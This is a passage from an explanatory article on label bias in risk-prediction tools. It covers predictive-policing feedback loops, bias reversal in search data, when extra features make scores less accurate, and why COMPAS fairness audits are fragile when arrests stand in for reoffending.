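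The study measures bias that enters through criminal history better than it measures bias in the label. Zilka and colleagues applied the instruments' existing formulas without retraining them on corrected outcomes, so the results do not show how better labels would change the formulas. The comparison also treats people with similar past offending as similar risks.

### How far the estimates depend on assumptions

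Everyone in the data has been arrested at least once. The simulation's main results are based on the assumption that these people committed all of the unrecorded offences, but people who have never been arrested must have committed some of them. If White offenders are less likely to be arrested, more of them will be missing from the data, and the simulation will assign too many offences to the White people who remain, which would make the gap look too large.

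In a sensitivity analysis, Zilka and colleagues reduced the share of offences assigned to people in the data to as little as 30%. Estimating the share separately for each group made the Black–White gap slightly smaller. They also varied how strongly past arrests affected who was assigned simulated offences, how many years of history counted and how they grouped offence counts. The gap persisted in every test, and its size depended more on the instrument than on these choices.

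The arrest rates are a weaker part of the analysis because they come from national surveys, and rates in Harris County may be quite different. To see how much this could matter, the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by two, three and five. At five times the original rates, the gap for the general arrest score doubled from 7.1 to 14.2 points.

They did not test smaller differences in arrest rates, reasoning that these would not increase the harm. But in the 16-state incident reports, violent crimes by Black offenders were less likely to lead to arrest. In a place where that was true of most offences, the gap would shrink and might reverse. The range of 4.5 to 10.7 points is therefore an estimate for one set of national arrest rates and does not cover every plausible local pattern.

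The results for Hispanic people are less reliable. Their scores were within about 1 point of those of non-Hispanic White people after the simulation, much as before. But the victimization survey had too little data on Hispanic offenders, so the researchers assumed that Hispanic and White people had the same arrest rates for property and violent crimes. The Hispanic results also varied much more in the sensitivity analysis.

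### Predictions that change the record

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed recording rate, but police can change that rate by acting on predictions. Predictive policing systems forecast where crime will occur so that police can patrol those places. If officers find more offences wherever they patrol, the new records will seem to confirm the forecast. Zilka and colleagues warn that arrest records produced this way could also make individual risk scores less reliable.

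Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared estimated drug use with recorded drug arrests in Oakland, California. They combined a national drug-use survey with a simulated population matching the city's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. But recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The estimates assume that national patterns of drug use apply to Oakland and, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) notes, that people commit drug crimes where they live.

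The researchers then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software. In this algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. In a further simulation, each patrol increased the number of crimes recorded in the targeted area by 20%. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger difference in crime between the targeted areas and the rest of the city.

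In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved mathematically why such loops can occur. They modelled patrol decisions as draws from an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the only patrol goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, which makes a return visit more likely.

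Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the second. If patrols were proportional to crime, the officer would go to the second neighbourhood 52% of the time. But if that neighbourhood already has 60% of the balls in the urn, it will gain about 62% of the new ones, so its share will keep rising. In the long run, the officer goes there every day. If the two crime rates are equal, the final split is random and depends on how many balls of each colour the urn had at the start, so the record doesn't show that the rates are equal.

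Crimes reported by residents weaken this effect because they enter the data no matter where police patrol, but they remove it only if the model gives little weight to crimes that officers discover. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of those discoveries. If police spend 90% of their time in one of two areas, the system should ignore 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations with the Oakland data, this brought the allocation of patrols close to the estimated distribution of drug use.

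The remedy assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate and that officers discover them at the true rate once they arrive. It corrects for where police patrol, but not for differences in what residents report.

### Bias in crimes that victims report

PredPol objected that the Oakland study did not reflect its product, because the company did not use arrests or drug offences. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the study's data were a version of the Oakland police's crime reports. This answers the objection about arrests but not the one about drug offences, since police discover most drug offences themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries.

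*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examines a system that used only reports from victims. The researchers chose Bogotá, Colombia, because a survey there had measured crime and reporting in each of 19 districts. Across these districts, the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%. The researchers simulated six years of crime, removed the unreported crimes and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day, the model selected as hot spots the 50 cells with the highest predictions, each cell covering one square kilometre.

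When the model was trained on all crimes, it selected about the right number of hot spots in each district. When it was trained only on reported crimes, it selected 20% of the correct number in Usaquén, the district with the highest victimization rate and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, it selected 26% too many.

The effective cutoffs also differed. On average, the lowest true crime rate that made a cell a hot spot was 2.7 times as high in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe as in Kennedy. Given the two reporting rates, the formula *c* ÷ *r* would predict a ratio of 1.9. The larger figure may partly reflect chance, because it depends on the least dangerous cell selected each day. The simulation included no patrols, so feedback can't explain the unequal cutoffs.

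### Deterrence and the direction of feedback

The feedback simulations assume that patrols uncover crime without preventing it. A patrol raises *r*, the chance that police record a crime, but it may also lower *p*, the chance that the crime happens. If the fall in *p* outweighs the rise in *r*, the area's recorded crime will fall and the algorithm will send fewer patrols there.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found evidence of both effects in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the police added two kinds of burglary to the crimes used for prediction, which changed the areas shown on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old areas without sending them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra police attention.

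Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 crimes per 1,000 targeted areas, while reports of traffic incidents appeared to rise. Feedback would therefore tend to be self-correcting in a system that predicts burglary, but could be self-reinforcing in one that predicts offences officers find during patrols. Racial disparities in arrests also grew, because arrests of White people for serious violent crimes fell and, on weaker evidence, arrests of Black people for traffic incidents rose.

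An earlier randomised trial in Los Angeles found no such disparity. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared days when officers used maps from an algorithm with days when they used maps from human analysts. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly. Arrests roughly doubled in the areas the algorithm chose, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

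The trial is stronger evidence of what officers did than a simulation would be, but it covered only some of the ways bias could arise. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which depend little on where police patrol. The trial lasted five to eight months in each police division, which is too short to show much about feedback that builds slowly. If the analysts' maps were biased too, comparing them with the algorithm's would not reveal the bias. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both methods. Two of the three researchers had helped develop the algorithm.

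Conventional policing can also produce feedback. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), Semsar, Waters and colleagues simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore and compared PredPol's method with simpler maps of past crime. Both methods concentrated patrols over time. PredPol's method was usually fairer and more accurate, although the researchers warn that it might do worse over a longer period. In some simulations, the excess patrols went to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. But the simulation treated police records as the true pattern of crime and used the same reporting rate everywhere, so it could not account for any bias already in those records.

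### When biased decisions make a model more favourable

Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that an algorithm trained on biased decisions can favour the group those decisions were biased against. In their model, police decide whom to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. They are biased against Black people, in that they search them on less suspicion than other people. The result of each search is recorded accurately, and the algorithm learns only from people who were searched. Officers also notice things that never enter the data, such as nervous behaviour.

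Suppose police stop 100 White people and 100 Black people. In each group, 50 people seem nervous and each have a 50% chance of carrying contraband, while the 50 who seem calm each have a 10% chance, so the average is 30% in both groups. Officers search all the Black people but only the White people who seem nervous.

| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 100 | 100 |
| People searched | 50 | 100 |
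| People found with contraband | 25 | 30 |
| Share of searches that find contraband | 50% | 30% |
| Share of stops that lead to a find | 25% | 30% |

Suppose police officers are prejudiced against Black people and search White people only when they seem most suspicious. The White people they search will then carry contraband more often than the Black people they search. An algorithm trained on these searches would therefore recommend fewer searches of Black people than if the officers had been fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It can also occur in hiring or admissions. If a prejudiced manager hires only exceptional candidates from one group, those employees will perform well, and a model trained on their performance will favour other applicants from that group.

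The predictions are still inaccurate after the reversal. In the example, the algorithm overestimates the risk for White people by 20 percentage points. If race is not an input to the algorithm, the effect may also go in either direction, depending on how strongly the other features correlate with race and which people are in the data because of the officers' bias.

### Why label bias breaks the result

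Bias reversal depends on leaving unsearched people out of the training data. If a developer includes them and labels them as having no contraband, the label means "searched and found with contraband", which gives the rates in the last row of the table. Black people then appear to carry contraband more often. Rambachan and Roth prove that with this label, predictions for Black people rise as officers become more biased against them. The same is true if the algorithm learns to predict the officers' decision to search.

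They tested both cases with data on searches by New York police from 2008 to 2013. They removed some searches to simulate different levels of bias, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the algorithm. As the simulated bias increased, an algorithm trained on search results placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while algorithms trained on either of the other two labels placed more.

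Recidivism data, like the label "searched and found with contraband", record only what police detect. A person who reoffends without being caught is recorded as a "no", so the recorded rate rises with police attention. Rambachan and Roth exclude errors in the outcome itself from their main result, such as when officers fabricate evidence against Black people or ignore evidence against White people.

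Bail data can contain both kinds of bias at once. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, 40% of whom would reoffend if released. Judges release everyone in B but only the lower-risk half of A, using information that is not in the dataset. Of the 500 people released in A, 100 reoffend and police arrest 60 of them. Of the 1,000 released in B, 400 reoffend and police arrest 120 of them. The recorded rate is 12% in both groups. A model trained on these records would correctly treat the groups as equally risky, but only because the judges' strictness towards A happens to cancel the heavier policing of A. It would also estimate the average risk in each group at 12% instead of 40%.

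## Can adding more information make a prediction worse?

Adding a feature to a model can make it worse at predicting the intended outcome if the label is biased. This contradicts the usual advice to developers to use every feature that helps predict the label.

### The usual advice

In Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in 'Kitchen Sink' Approaches to Data* (2024), law professor Julian Nyarko describes the "kitchen sink" approach, in which developers give a model as much data as they can because they assume that more data can't hurt. If shoe size or the price of coffee helped to predict recidivism, they would want to use it.

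Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues against removing race from medical risk scores. His argument assumes that doctors know the true risk of a disease for every combination of patient characteristics they observe. One more characteristic lets them divide patients into finer groups and choose the best treatment for each group. Patients cannot do worse on average, because doctors can always ignore the new characteristic.

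Developers of criminal justice tools have reasoned the same way. In *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, Barnes and Hyatt (2012) describe a tool that Philadelphia's probation department used to decide how closely to supervise people. They tested hundreds of predictors and used 53, noting "little penalty for including additional predictors." A person's home ZIP code (a US postcode) was among the more important predictors in the 2011 version.

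ZIP codes became controversial when Philadelphia planned a similar tool for bail. Richard Berk, a criminologist who helped develop the probation tool, said that leaving out race and ZIP codes would make courts mistakenly detain and release more people, according to City & State PA's *Should your race or ZIP code determine jail time?* (2016). Barnes told the magazine that a predictor correlated with the outcome "can only benefit" such a model, though the benefit may be small. The probation department had already dropped ZIP codes from its tool that May.

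These arguments assume that the label is the outcome that matters. Manski's doctors know the true risk of disease, but a court's data show only the risk of arrest, so adding ZIP codes may improve predictions of arrest without improving predictions of crime.

### When the advice holds

The advice still holds if the proxy differs from the intended outcome only by independent noise, which is random error unrelated to any of the features. Suppose a faulty scanner adds a random number of points, averaging three, to each student's exam mark. A model trained on these marks will predict three points too many for every student. Since this error is the same for everyone, a feature that improves predictions of the recorded mark also improves predictions of the true one.

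The advice also holds for a yes-or-no outcome if the recording rate is the same for everyone and there are no false records. Every score is then too low by the same proportion, and an informative feature still brings the scores closer to the truth.

### When a simpler model is better

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when the advice fails. As before, Y* is the intended outcome and Y is the proxy. X now stands for the features that both models use, and Z for the extra feature or features that a developer might add. They compare two scores, both trained on the proxy:

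- The simple score is the average of Y among people with the same X.
- The fuller score is the average of Y among people with the same X and the same Z.

They measure error as the average squared difference between the score and Y*. The effect of adding Z is then:

error of fuller score − error of simple score = *V* − 2 × *C*

Here *V* is the variance of the fuller score and *C* is its covariance with Y*, both computed among people with the same X and then averaged over all values of X. *C* is positive if people with higher scores tend to have more of the intended outcome than others with the same X, and negative if they tend to have less.

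Theorem 1 in the paper follows from this equation. *V* is never negative, so if *C* is zero or negative, the simple score is at least as accurate as the fuller one, and strictly more accurate if the two scores differ.

The proof compares people with the same X. The simple model gives them all the same score, which is the average of their scores in the fuller model. Adding Z therefore spreads out their scores without changing the average. This spread adds *V* to the squared error, and that is the only change if the spread is unrelated to the intended outcome. If people with more of the intended outcome tend to get higher scores, the error also falls by 2 × *C*. If they tend to get lower scores, the error rises further.

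*V* is also the amount by which adding Z reduces the error in predicting the proxy. A developer who tests both models on the record will see an improvement of *V*, even if the fuller model is worse at predicting the intended outcome. If the noise is independent, *C* equals *V*, so adding Z also reduces the error in predicting the intended outcome by *V*.

Corollary 1 gives a simpler rule for when to leave out a single extra feature. The rule applies if, among people with the same X, the feature's correlations with the proxy and with the intended outcome have opposite signs. It also applies if the feature is correlated with the proxy but not with the intended outcome.

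The rule assumes that the fuller score is linear in Z, meaning each extra unit of Z changes the score by the same amount, whatever the person's other features. The direction of that change then matches the sign of Z's correlation with the proxy. If Z's correlation with the intended outcome has the opposite sign, Z moves scores the wrong way, and *C* is negative. In a random forest, such as Philadelphia's tool, the effect of a ZIP code might depend on a person's age, so a developer would need to check the condition in Theorem 1 instead.

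### Neighbourhood, behaviour and arrest

If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences and is therefore less likely to offend in future. But a model trained on arrests will give that person the higher risk score, because people in that area are more likely to be arrested.

The earlier example illustrates this if group A lives in a heavily policed area and group B in a lightly policed one. The recording rates are still 60% for A and 30% for B. In each group, half the people have offended before and have a 60% chance of offending in future, and the other half have a 20% chance.

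| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| **People with a criminal record** | 300 | 150 |
| True chance of offending | 60% | 60% |
| Simple score (record only) | 30% | 30% |
| Fuller score (record and area) | 36% | 18% |
| **People without a record** | 700 | 850 |
| True chance of offending | 31% | 36% |
| Simple score (record only) | 15% | 15% |
| Fuller score (record and area) | 19% | 11% |

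Among people without a record, those in the heavily policed area are less likely to offend, because police have already caught most of the area's past offenders. But the fuller model gives them a higher score, 19% instead of 11%. That is even higher than the 18% it gives people with a record in the lightly policed area, whose true chance of offending is 60%.

Policing and offending are unrelated in the example as a whole, since both areas have the same number of offenders. They become related only when the model compares people with the same arrest record. Offending and policing both cause arrests, so if two people have the same record, the one who has had more police attention has probably offended less. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and holding it fixed can create a correlation between causes that were unrelated.

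Zanger-Tishler and colleagues study this effect in a mathematical model with a past and a future period. It measures policing, behaviour and arrests by how far each person is from the average:

- behaviour = β × policing + personal tendency
- arrests = α × policing + γ × behaviour + chance

A fourth number, δ, describes how strongly a person's tendency to offend persists from one period to the next. The simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests, and the fuller model also uses the level of policing. The researchers set α, γ and δ to 0.4 and varied β, the correlation between policing and behaviour.

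When β is zero, their equations give the following average squared errors.

| Information used | Error for future arrests | Error for future behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (everyone gets the average score) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and policing | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Although the fuller model is the best at predicting arrests, it predicts behaviour less accurately than any other model, and less accurately than treating everyone as average would.

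In the supplement to their paper, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in this model, more policing is always associated with more future arrests among people with equal past arrests. When β is zero, the covariance between policing and future behaviour among those people is −α × γ × δ, or −0.064 with the values above. The two associations have opposite signs, so by Corollary 1, the prediction should exclude policing.

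The level of policing is still useful, but training on arrests gives it the wrong weight. When β is zero, the fuller score adds 0.37 for each unit of policing, while the best prediction of behaviour would subtract 0.08. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) shows that a statistical correction can outperform both models here if its assumptions are right.

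### Felony arrests with simulated reoffending

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then examined records of 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic White people in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict rearrest. The simpler model used a person's age and number of previous arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a "high policing" area, meaning a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

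The records do not show who reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending. They gave each person a chance of reoffending that depended on age, past arrests and a number called ρ (rho), which set how much an arrest in a high-policing area raised or lowered that chance. For example, their formula gives a 30-year-old with two previous arrests a 43% chance of reoffending if the arrest took place outside a high-policing area. If it took place inside one, the chance is 21% when ρ is −1 and 67% when ρ is +1.

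The measure of performance was how often each model gave a higher score to a person who reoffended than to one who did not. The simple model did better when ρ was negative, and the fuller model did better when ρ was positive enough. Which model is better therefore depends on whether people arrested in high-policing areas are more or less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with equally long records.

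The simulation cannot show which values of ρ are realistic. Heavier policing would tend to make ρ negative, as in the table of residents with and without a record. But a district may have many arrests because it has more crime, which could make ρ positive. The effects of age and past arrests on simulated offending are also based on their relationship with rearrest. If police are quicker to arrest young people, for example, the simulated offending would share that bias.

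### Choosing patients for a health programme

For their other case study, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data that included both a proxy and a more direct measure of the intended outcome. The data came from Obermeyer and colleagues' well-known study of a tool that used medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Health systems use such tools to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care.

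Both new models predicted future medical costs. The larger one used 150 predictors, including current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The simpler one used 128, all about current health. The researchers then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year, which was their measure of high need.

The simple model identified more high-need patients than the fuller one, no matter how many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. Past costs help predict future costs, but they partly reflect access to care. White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, so the fuller model gave more weight to expected spending and less to expected illness.

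This evidence is stronger than the arrest study's because the researchers did not have to choose a relationship between the proxy and the intended outcome. However, to protect patients' privacy, Obermeyer and colleagues filled the public dataset with artificial values that approximate the patterns in the real records. The count of chronic diseases may also miss illness among people who rarely see a doctor. Because the simple model left out 22 predictors at once, the comparison does not show which of them made the predictions worse.

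### How far the rule can guide developers

A developer can use the training data to calculate a feature's correlation with the proxy, but usually not with the intended outcome, which is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the intended outcome for a small sample of people where possible, or simulating it under a range of assumptions. They advise particular caution with features that have no direct connection to the risk. A court cannot measure all crime even in a small sample, so its decision to include neighbourhood depends on a judgement about how policing and crime are related.

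The sign rule also misses some harmful features, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary. A feature that is correlated with the proxy and the intended outcome in the same direction can still increase the error if *C* is positive but less than half of *V*. For a yes-or-no feature, this happens when the true difference between people with and without it is less than half the difference in their scores. In the table of residents, the fuller model gives people with a record a score of 36% in the heavily policed area and 18% in the other. Those scores would be more accurate than a single score for both areas only if the true risk were more than 9 percentage points higher in the heavily policed area.

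This happens over a wide range of values in the arrest model. With α, γ and δ at 0.4, the signs are opposite only when β is below about 0.09, but the simple model predicts behaviour better until β reaches about 0.38. A developer who kept policing as a predictor because it seemed to have a modest positive correlation with crime could still make the predictions worse.

In some data the extra feature makes little difference. Mikhaeil and colleagues used a US health survey that recorded whether people had been diagnosed with diabetes and whether their blood sugar showed they had it. Other researchers had estimated that 29% of diabetics without health insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. Adding insurance status to a model trained on diagnoses barely changed its accuracy measures for predicting diabetes, and the models with and without it both classified 85.8%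 of people correctly. Mikhaeil and colleagues nevertheless write that adding it makes the predictions worse.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares several datasets and finds that label bias increases unfairness more when the features reveal more about group membership. Removing such features can then help. In the COMPAS data, where the features reveal less about group membership, even the highest level of label bias did not significantly change the fairness measure.

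In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found the same pattern as in the arrest model, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the intended outcome, then created a biased label by raising men's scores and lowering women's. One model used 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades and work experience. A "kitchen sink" model also used about 1,000 numbers that a language model had produced from the text of each application. An applicant's gender could be predicted almost perfectly from those numbers. The kitchen sink model predicted the biased scores more accurately than the first model did, but the original scores less accurately.

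Isley and colleagues note that the 2024 paper offers no method for choosing which features to remove, and they propose keeping only those that experts consider relevant. This worked well when the bias depended on gender, which was not among the 396 measures and could be predicted only weakly from them. In another simulation, they biased the scores in favour of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The relevant measures included field of study, so the model could learn this bias directly, and the quality of the students it selected fell as the bias grew.

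## Why can a tool look fair on the record and be unfair on the intended outcome?

A fairness test compares a tool's errors across groups, usually by checking its predictions against the same kind of record that supplied the training labels. If the record misses more reoffenders in one group, the test counts more correct predictions in that group as mistakes. A tool can therefore pass the test even though it predicts reoffending less well for one group, or fail even though it predicts equally well for both.

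### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who had no new arrest within two years, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants, which means its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. Its false negative rate was higher for White defendants, because it failed to flag a larger share of those who did have a new arrest.

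Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, and several researchers replied that unequal error rates do not show bias. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, describe the two properties that the tool's defenders preferred, calibration and predictive parity. Calibration here means that people with the same score are equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race. Predictive parity means that flagged people in each group are equally likely to be arrested again. COMPAS appeared to have both properties.

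Researchers then proved that when groups have different arrest rates, an imperfect tool cannot have predictive parity and equal error rates at the same time. Let *q* be the share of a group with a new arrest, *v* the share of flagged people with a new arrest, and *m* the false negative rate. Then:

false positive rate = [*q* ÷ (1 − *q*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × (1 − *m*)

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups, the group with the higher rearrest rate must have the higher false positive rate. But every term in the formula changes if some reoffenders are missing from the record. Both sides of the ProPublica debate had treated rearrest as equivalent to reoffending, including the people who concluded that ProPublica had found only a side effect of Black defendants' higher rearrest rate.

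### A fair tool that looks unfair

Groups A and B from the earlier example each have 1,000 people, 400 of whom reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in A and 30% of those in B. Suppose a tool flags 300 of the 400 reoffenders and 150 of the 600 other people in each group, so its error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose also that police are as likely to arrest a reoffender the tool flagged as one it missed.

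| | Group A, judged by arrests | Group B, judged by arrests | Either group, judged by reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 35.5% (270 of 760) | 40.9% (360 of 880) | 25% (150 of 600) |
| False negative rate | 25% (60 of 240) | 25% (30 of 120) | 25% (100 of 400) |
| Share of flagged people with the outcome | 40% (180 of 450) | 20% (90 of 450) | 67% (300 of 450) |

The tool correctly flagged some reoffenders in B whom police never caught. The arrest data count them as people who did not reoffend, so the tool seems to flag more harmless people in B, and its flags seem to be right half as often. These uncaught reoffenders account for the whole difference, but an auditor with only the arrest data would conclude that the tool is unfair to B.

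The measured false negative rate is correct only because being flagged does not change the chance that a person's offence is recorded. If a court supervised flagged people more closely, officers would catch more of their offences, and the measured false negative rate would be too low.

### An unfair tool that looks fair

Suppose the developers respond to the audit by adjusting the tool until 30% of flagged people in each group have a record. The rate can't be any higher in B, because police catch only 30% of reoffenders there. In A, even choosing people at random would give a rate of 24%.

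| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 750 | 250 |
| Flagged people with a record | 225 (30%) | 75 (30%) |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 375 (50%) | 250 (100%) |
| People not flagged | 250 | 750 |
| Unflagged people with a record | 15 (6%) | 45 (6%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 25 (10%) | 150 (20%) |

The tool now passes the calibration test, because in both groups flagged people have a 30% chance of a record and unflagged people have a 6% chance. But it flags 375 of the 600 people in A who would not reoffend and none of the 600 in B. It also misses 150 reoffenders in B, compared with 25 in A.

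These numbers are extreme, but any tool calibrated this way has the same flaw, because the same score represents twice as much true risk in B as in A.

The false positive rate in the arrest data would also be higher in A (69%) than in B (20%). A defender of the tool could attribute this to A's higher rearrest rate, as COMPAS's defenders did. That defence would be wrong in this example, because the two groups reoffend equally often.

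### How much error would change the COMPAS findings?

Nobody knows how many people in the COMPAS data reoffended without being arrested. In a paper that predates the 16-state study, Fogliato and colleagues therefore used a sensitivity analysis to find how many of these "hidden recidivists" it would take to overturn each finding about fairness.

The analysis assumes that nobody was arrested wrongly and, for simplicity, that the record is complete for Black defendants. It then adds recidivists missing from the record to the White group. The number added can also represent how many more offenders the record misses among White defendants than among Black defendants.

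The effect depends on whether the tool flagged the hidden recidivists, which the data cannot show. The researchers therefore calculated the two extremes. If *N* people have no record, the tool flagged *F* of them, and *h* of the *N* are hidden recidivists, then:

(*F* − *h*) ÷ (*N* − *h*) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ *F* ÷ (*N* − *h*)

In the running example, the fair tool flagged 360 of the 880 people in group B who have no record. Even an auditor who knew that 280 of those 880 people were hidden recidivists could conclude only that the true false positive rate was between 13% and 60%, and the true false negative rate between 8% and 78%. The lower limits apply if the tool flagged all the hidden recidivists, and the upper limits if it flagged none.

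In the COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rate was 12 percentage points lower for White defendants than for Black defendants. Fogliato and colleagues considered the case where the true rates were equal and hidden recidivists accounted for the whole difference. Under most assumptions about which of these recidivists the tool had flagged, the racial gaps in its error rates grew. They should have disappeared if they were only a side effect of unequal reoffending.

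COMPAS flagged 23% of White defendants without a new arrest and 52% of those with one. Suppose it flagged 40% of the hidden recidivists, the White defendants who reoffended without being arrested. Moving them out of the "did not reoffend" group would lower the White false positive rate, because 40% is above that group's 23%. Adding them to the reoffenders would raise the White false negative rate, because 40% is below the 52% flagged among those arrested. Both changes would widen the gap with Black defendants. The gap in false positive rates would shrink only if the tool had flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists, and the gap in false negative rates only if it had flagged more than 52%, so the two gaps could not both shrink.

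The calibration defence was also fragile. If hidden recidivists made up 7% of White defendants, COMPAS could fail a standard calibration test no matter which defendants they were. At 4%, whether it failed would depend on who they were. COMPAS could fail a second test with just 20 hidden recidivists if they all scored 8 out of 10, the score at which Black and White arrest rates already differed most. With a limit on how many could share a score, 30 were enough. But failing such a test means only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the difference may still be small.

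Northpointe had also argued that COMPAS was equally accurate for both races. In each group, the tool scored a person with a new arrest higher than a person without one about 69% of the time. If 5% of White defendants reoffended without being arrested, the true figure for that group could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% did, it could range from 51%, barely better than guessing, to 84%.

Label error can also make a tool look biased when it isn't. Fogliato and colleagues built a model with data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006, and it seemed to overestimate White people's risk. That finding could disappear if just 3% of the White group had reoffended without being recorded. For it to disappear in the second calibration test, the record would need to omit 6.9% of White reoffenders. An agency that lowered White people's scores to correct the model would widen the racial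 gap in decisions, perhaps in response to a bias that did not exist.

These are worst cases, and the researchers think hidden recidivists are more likely to be spread across the range of scores. The analysis also assumes which group has more hidden recidivists. In places where police miss more Black offenders, as the 16-state data suggest they do for some violent crimes, the extra hidden recidivists would be in the Black group, and the gaps in COMPAS's error rates would tend to shrink.

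### Which fairness measures are most fragile?

*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of analysis into a general method with public software. The user describes how the data may be wrong and sets a limit on the amount of error. The program then searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit those assumptions.

The method reproduced the earlier COMPAS limits and made it easy to change the assumptions behind them. For example, if the user assumes that recording depends only on a person's group, the false negative rate in the record is exactly right, as it was in the running example, and the ranges for the other measures narrow. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, and recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible.

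They then tested three kinds of model on 14 datasets that fairness researchers often use. Demographic parity, which requires a tool to flag the same share of each group, was the least sensitive to errors in the data, and predictive parity was the most sensitive. The fair tool in the running example shows why. It flags 45% of each group regardless of errors in the arrest data. But the share of flagged people with a record depends on what gets recorded, and was 40% in one group and 20% in the other.

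Demographic parity is robust to measurement bias because it doesn't use the outcome. A tool that flagged 45% of each group at random would also satisfy it, so satisfying it doesn't show whether the tool flagged the right people.

Label bias can also combine with missing data. Fawkes and colleagues allowed 5% of the labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing in a widely used dataset on adults' incomes. The possible gap in error rates then rose to its maximum, so the test could not rule out any level of unfairness.

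These problems have made some researchers more cautious about using COMPAS as a test case. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) includes COMPAS results only for comparison with earlier work, and warns that there is no trustworthy record of who reoffended. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* repeats advice against using COMPAS to demonstrate new fairness methods at all, because results taken out of context could mislead the debate about criminal justice.

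### Training a model to be fair on a biased label

Developers can train a model under a fairness constraint, which means looking for the most accurate model that passes a fairness test. If the labels are biased, the constraint can make the model worse for everyone.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives a small example in which one group's labels are all correct and a quarter of the other group's are wrong. Without a constraint, the best model for each group makes no mistakes. The researchers then require equal true positive rates, so the model must identify the same share of positive cases in each group. The resulting model identifies 50% in both groups according to the recorded labels, but 50% in the first group and 67% in the second according to the correct labels. The constraint has made the model less accurate for both groups and created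 a gap between them.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) reports similar harm in simulated tests of equalized odds, a constraint that requires equal false positive and false negative rates between groups. The more the minority and majority groups differed in their amount of label error, the less the constrained model's predictions for the minority group resembled those of the best possible model.

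*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports that changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative widened the gap in true positive rates much more than having too few people from that group did. Even with weak label bias, leaving the group out of the training data could give better results than training on its faulty labels.

Yet requiring equal true positive rates across groups can sometimes correct for label bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that this constraint can recover the best model when some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases are wrongly labeled negative. The proof assumes that every positive case in the group is equally likely to be mislabeled, and that the best model would satisfy the constraint if the labels were correct.

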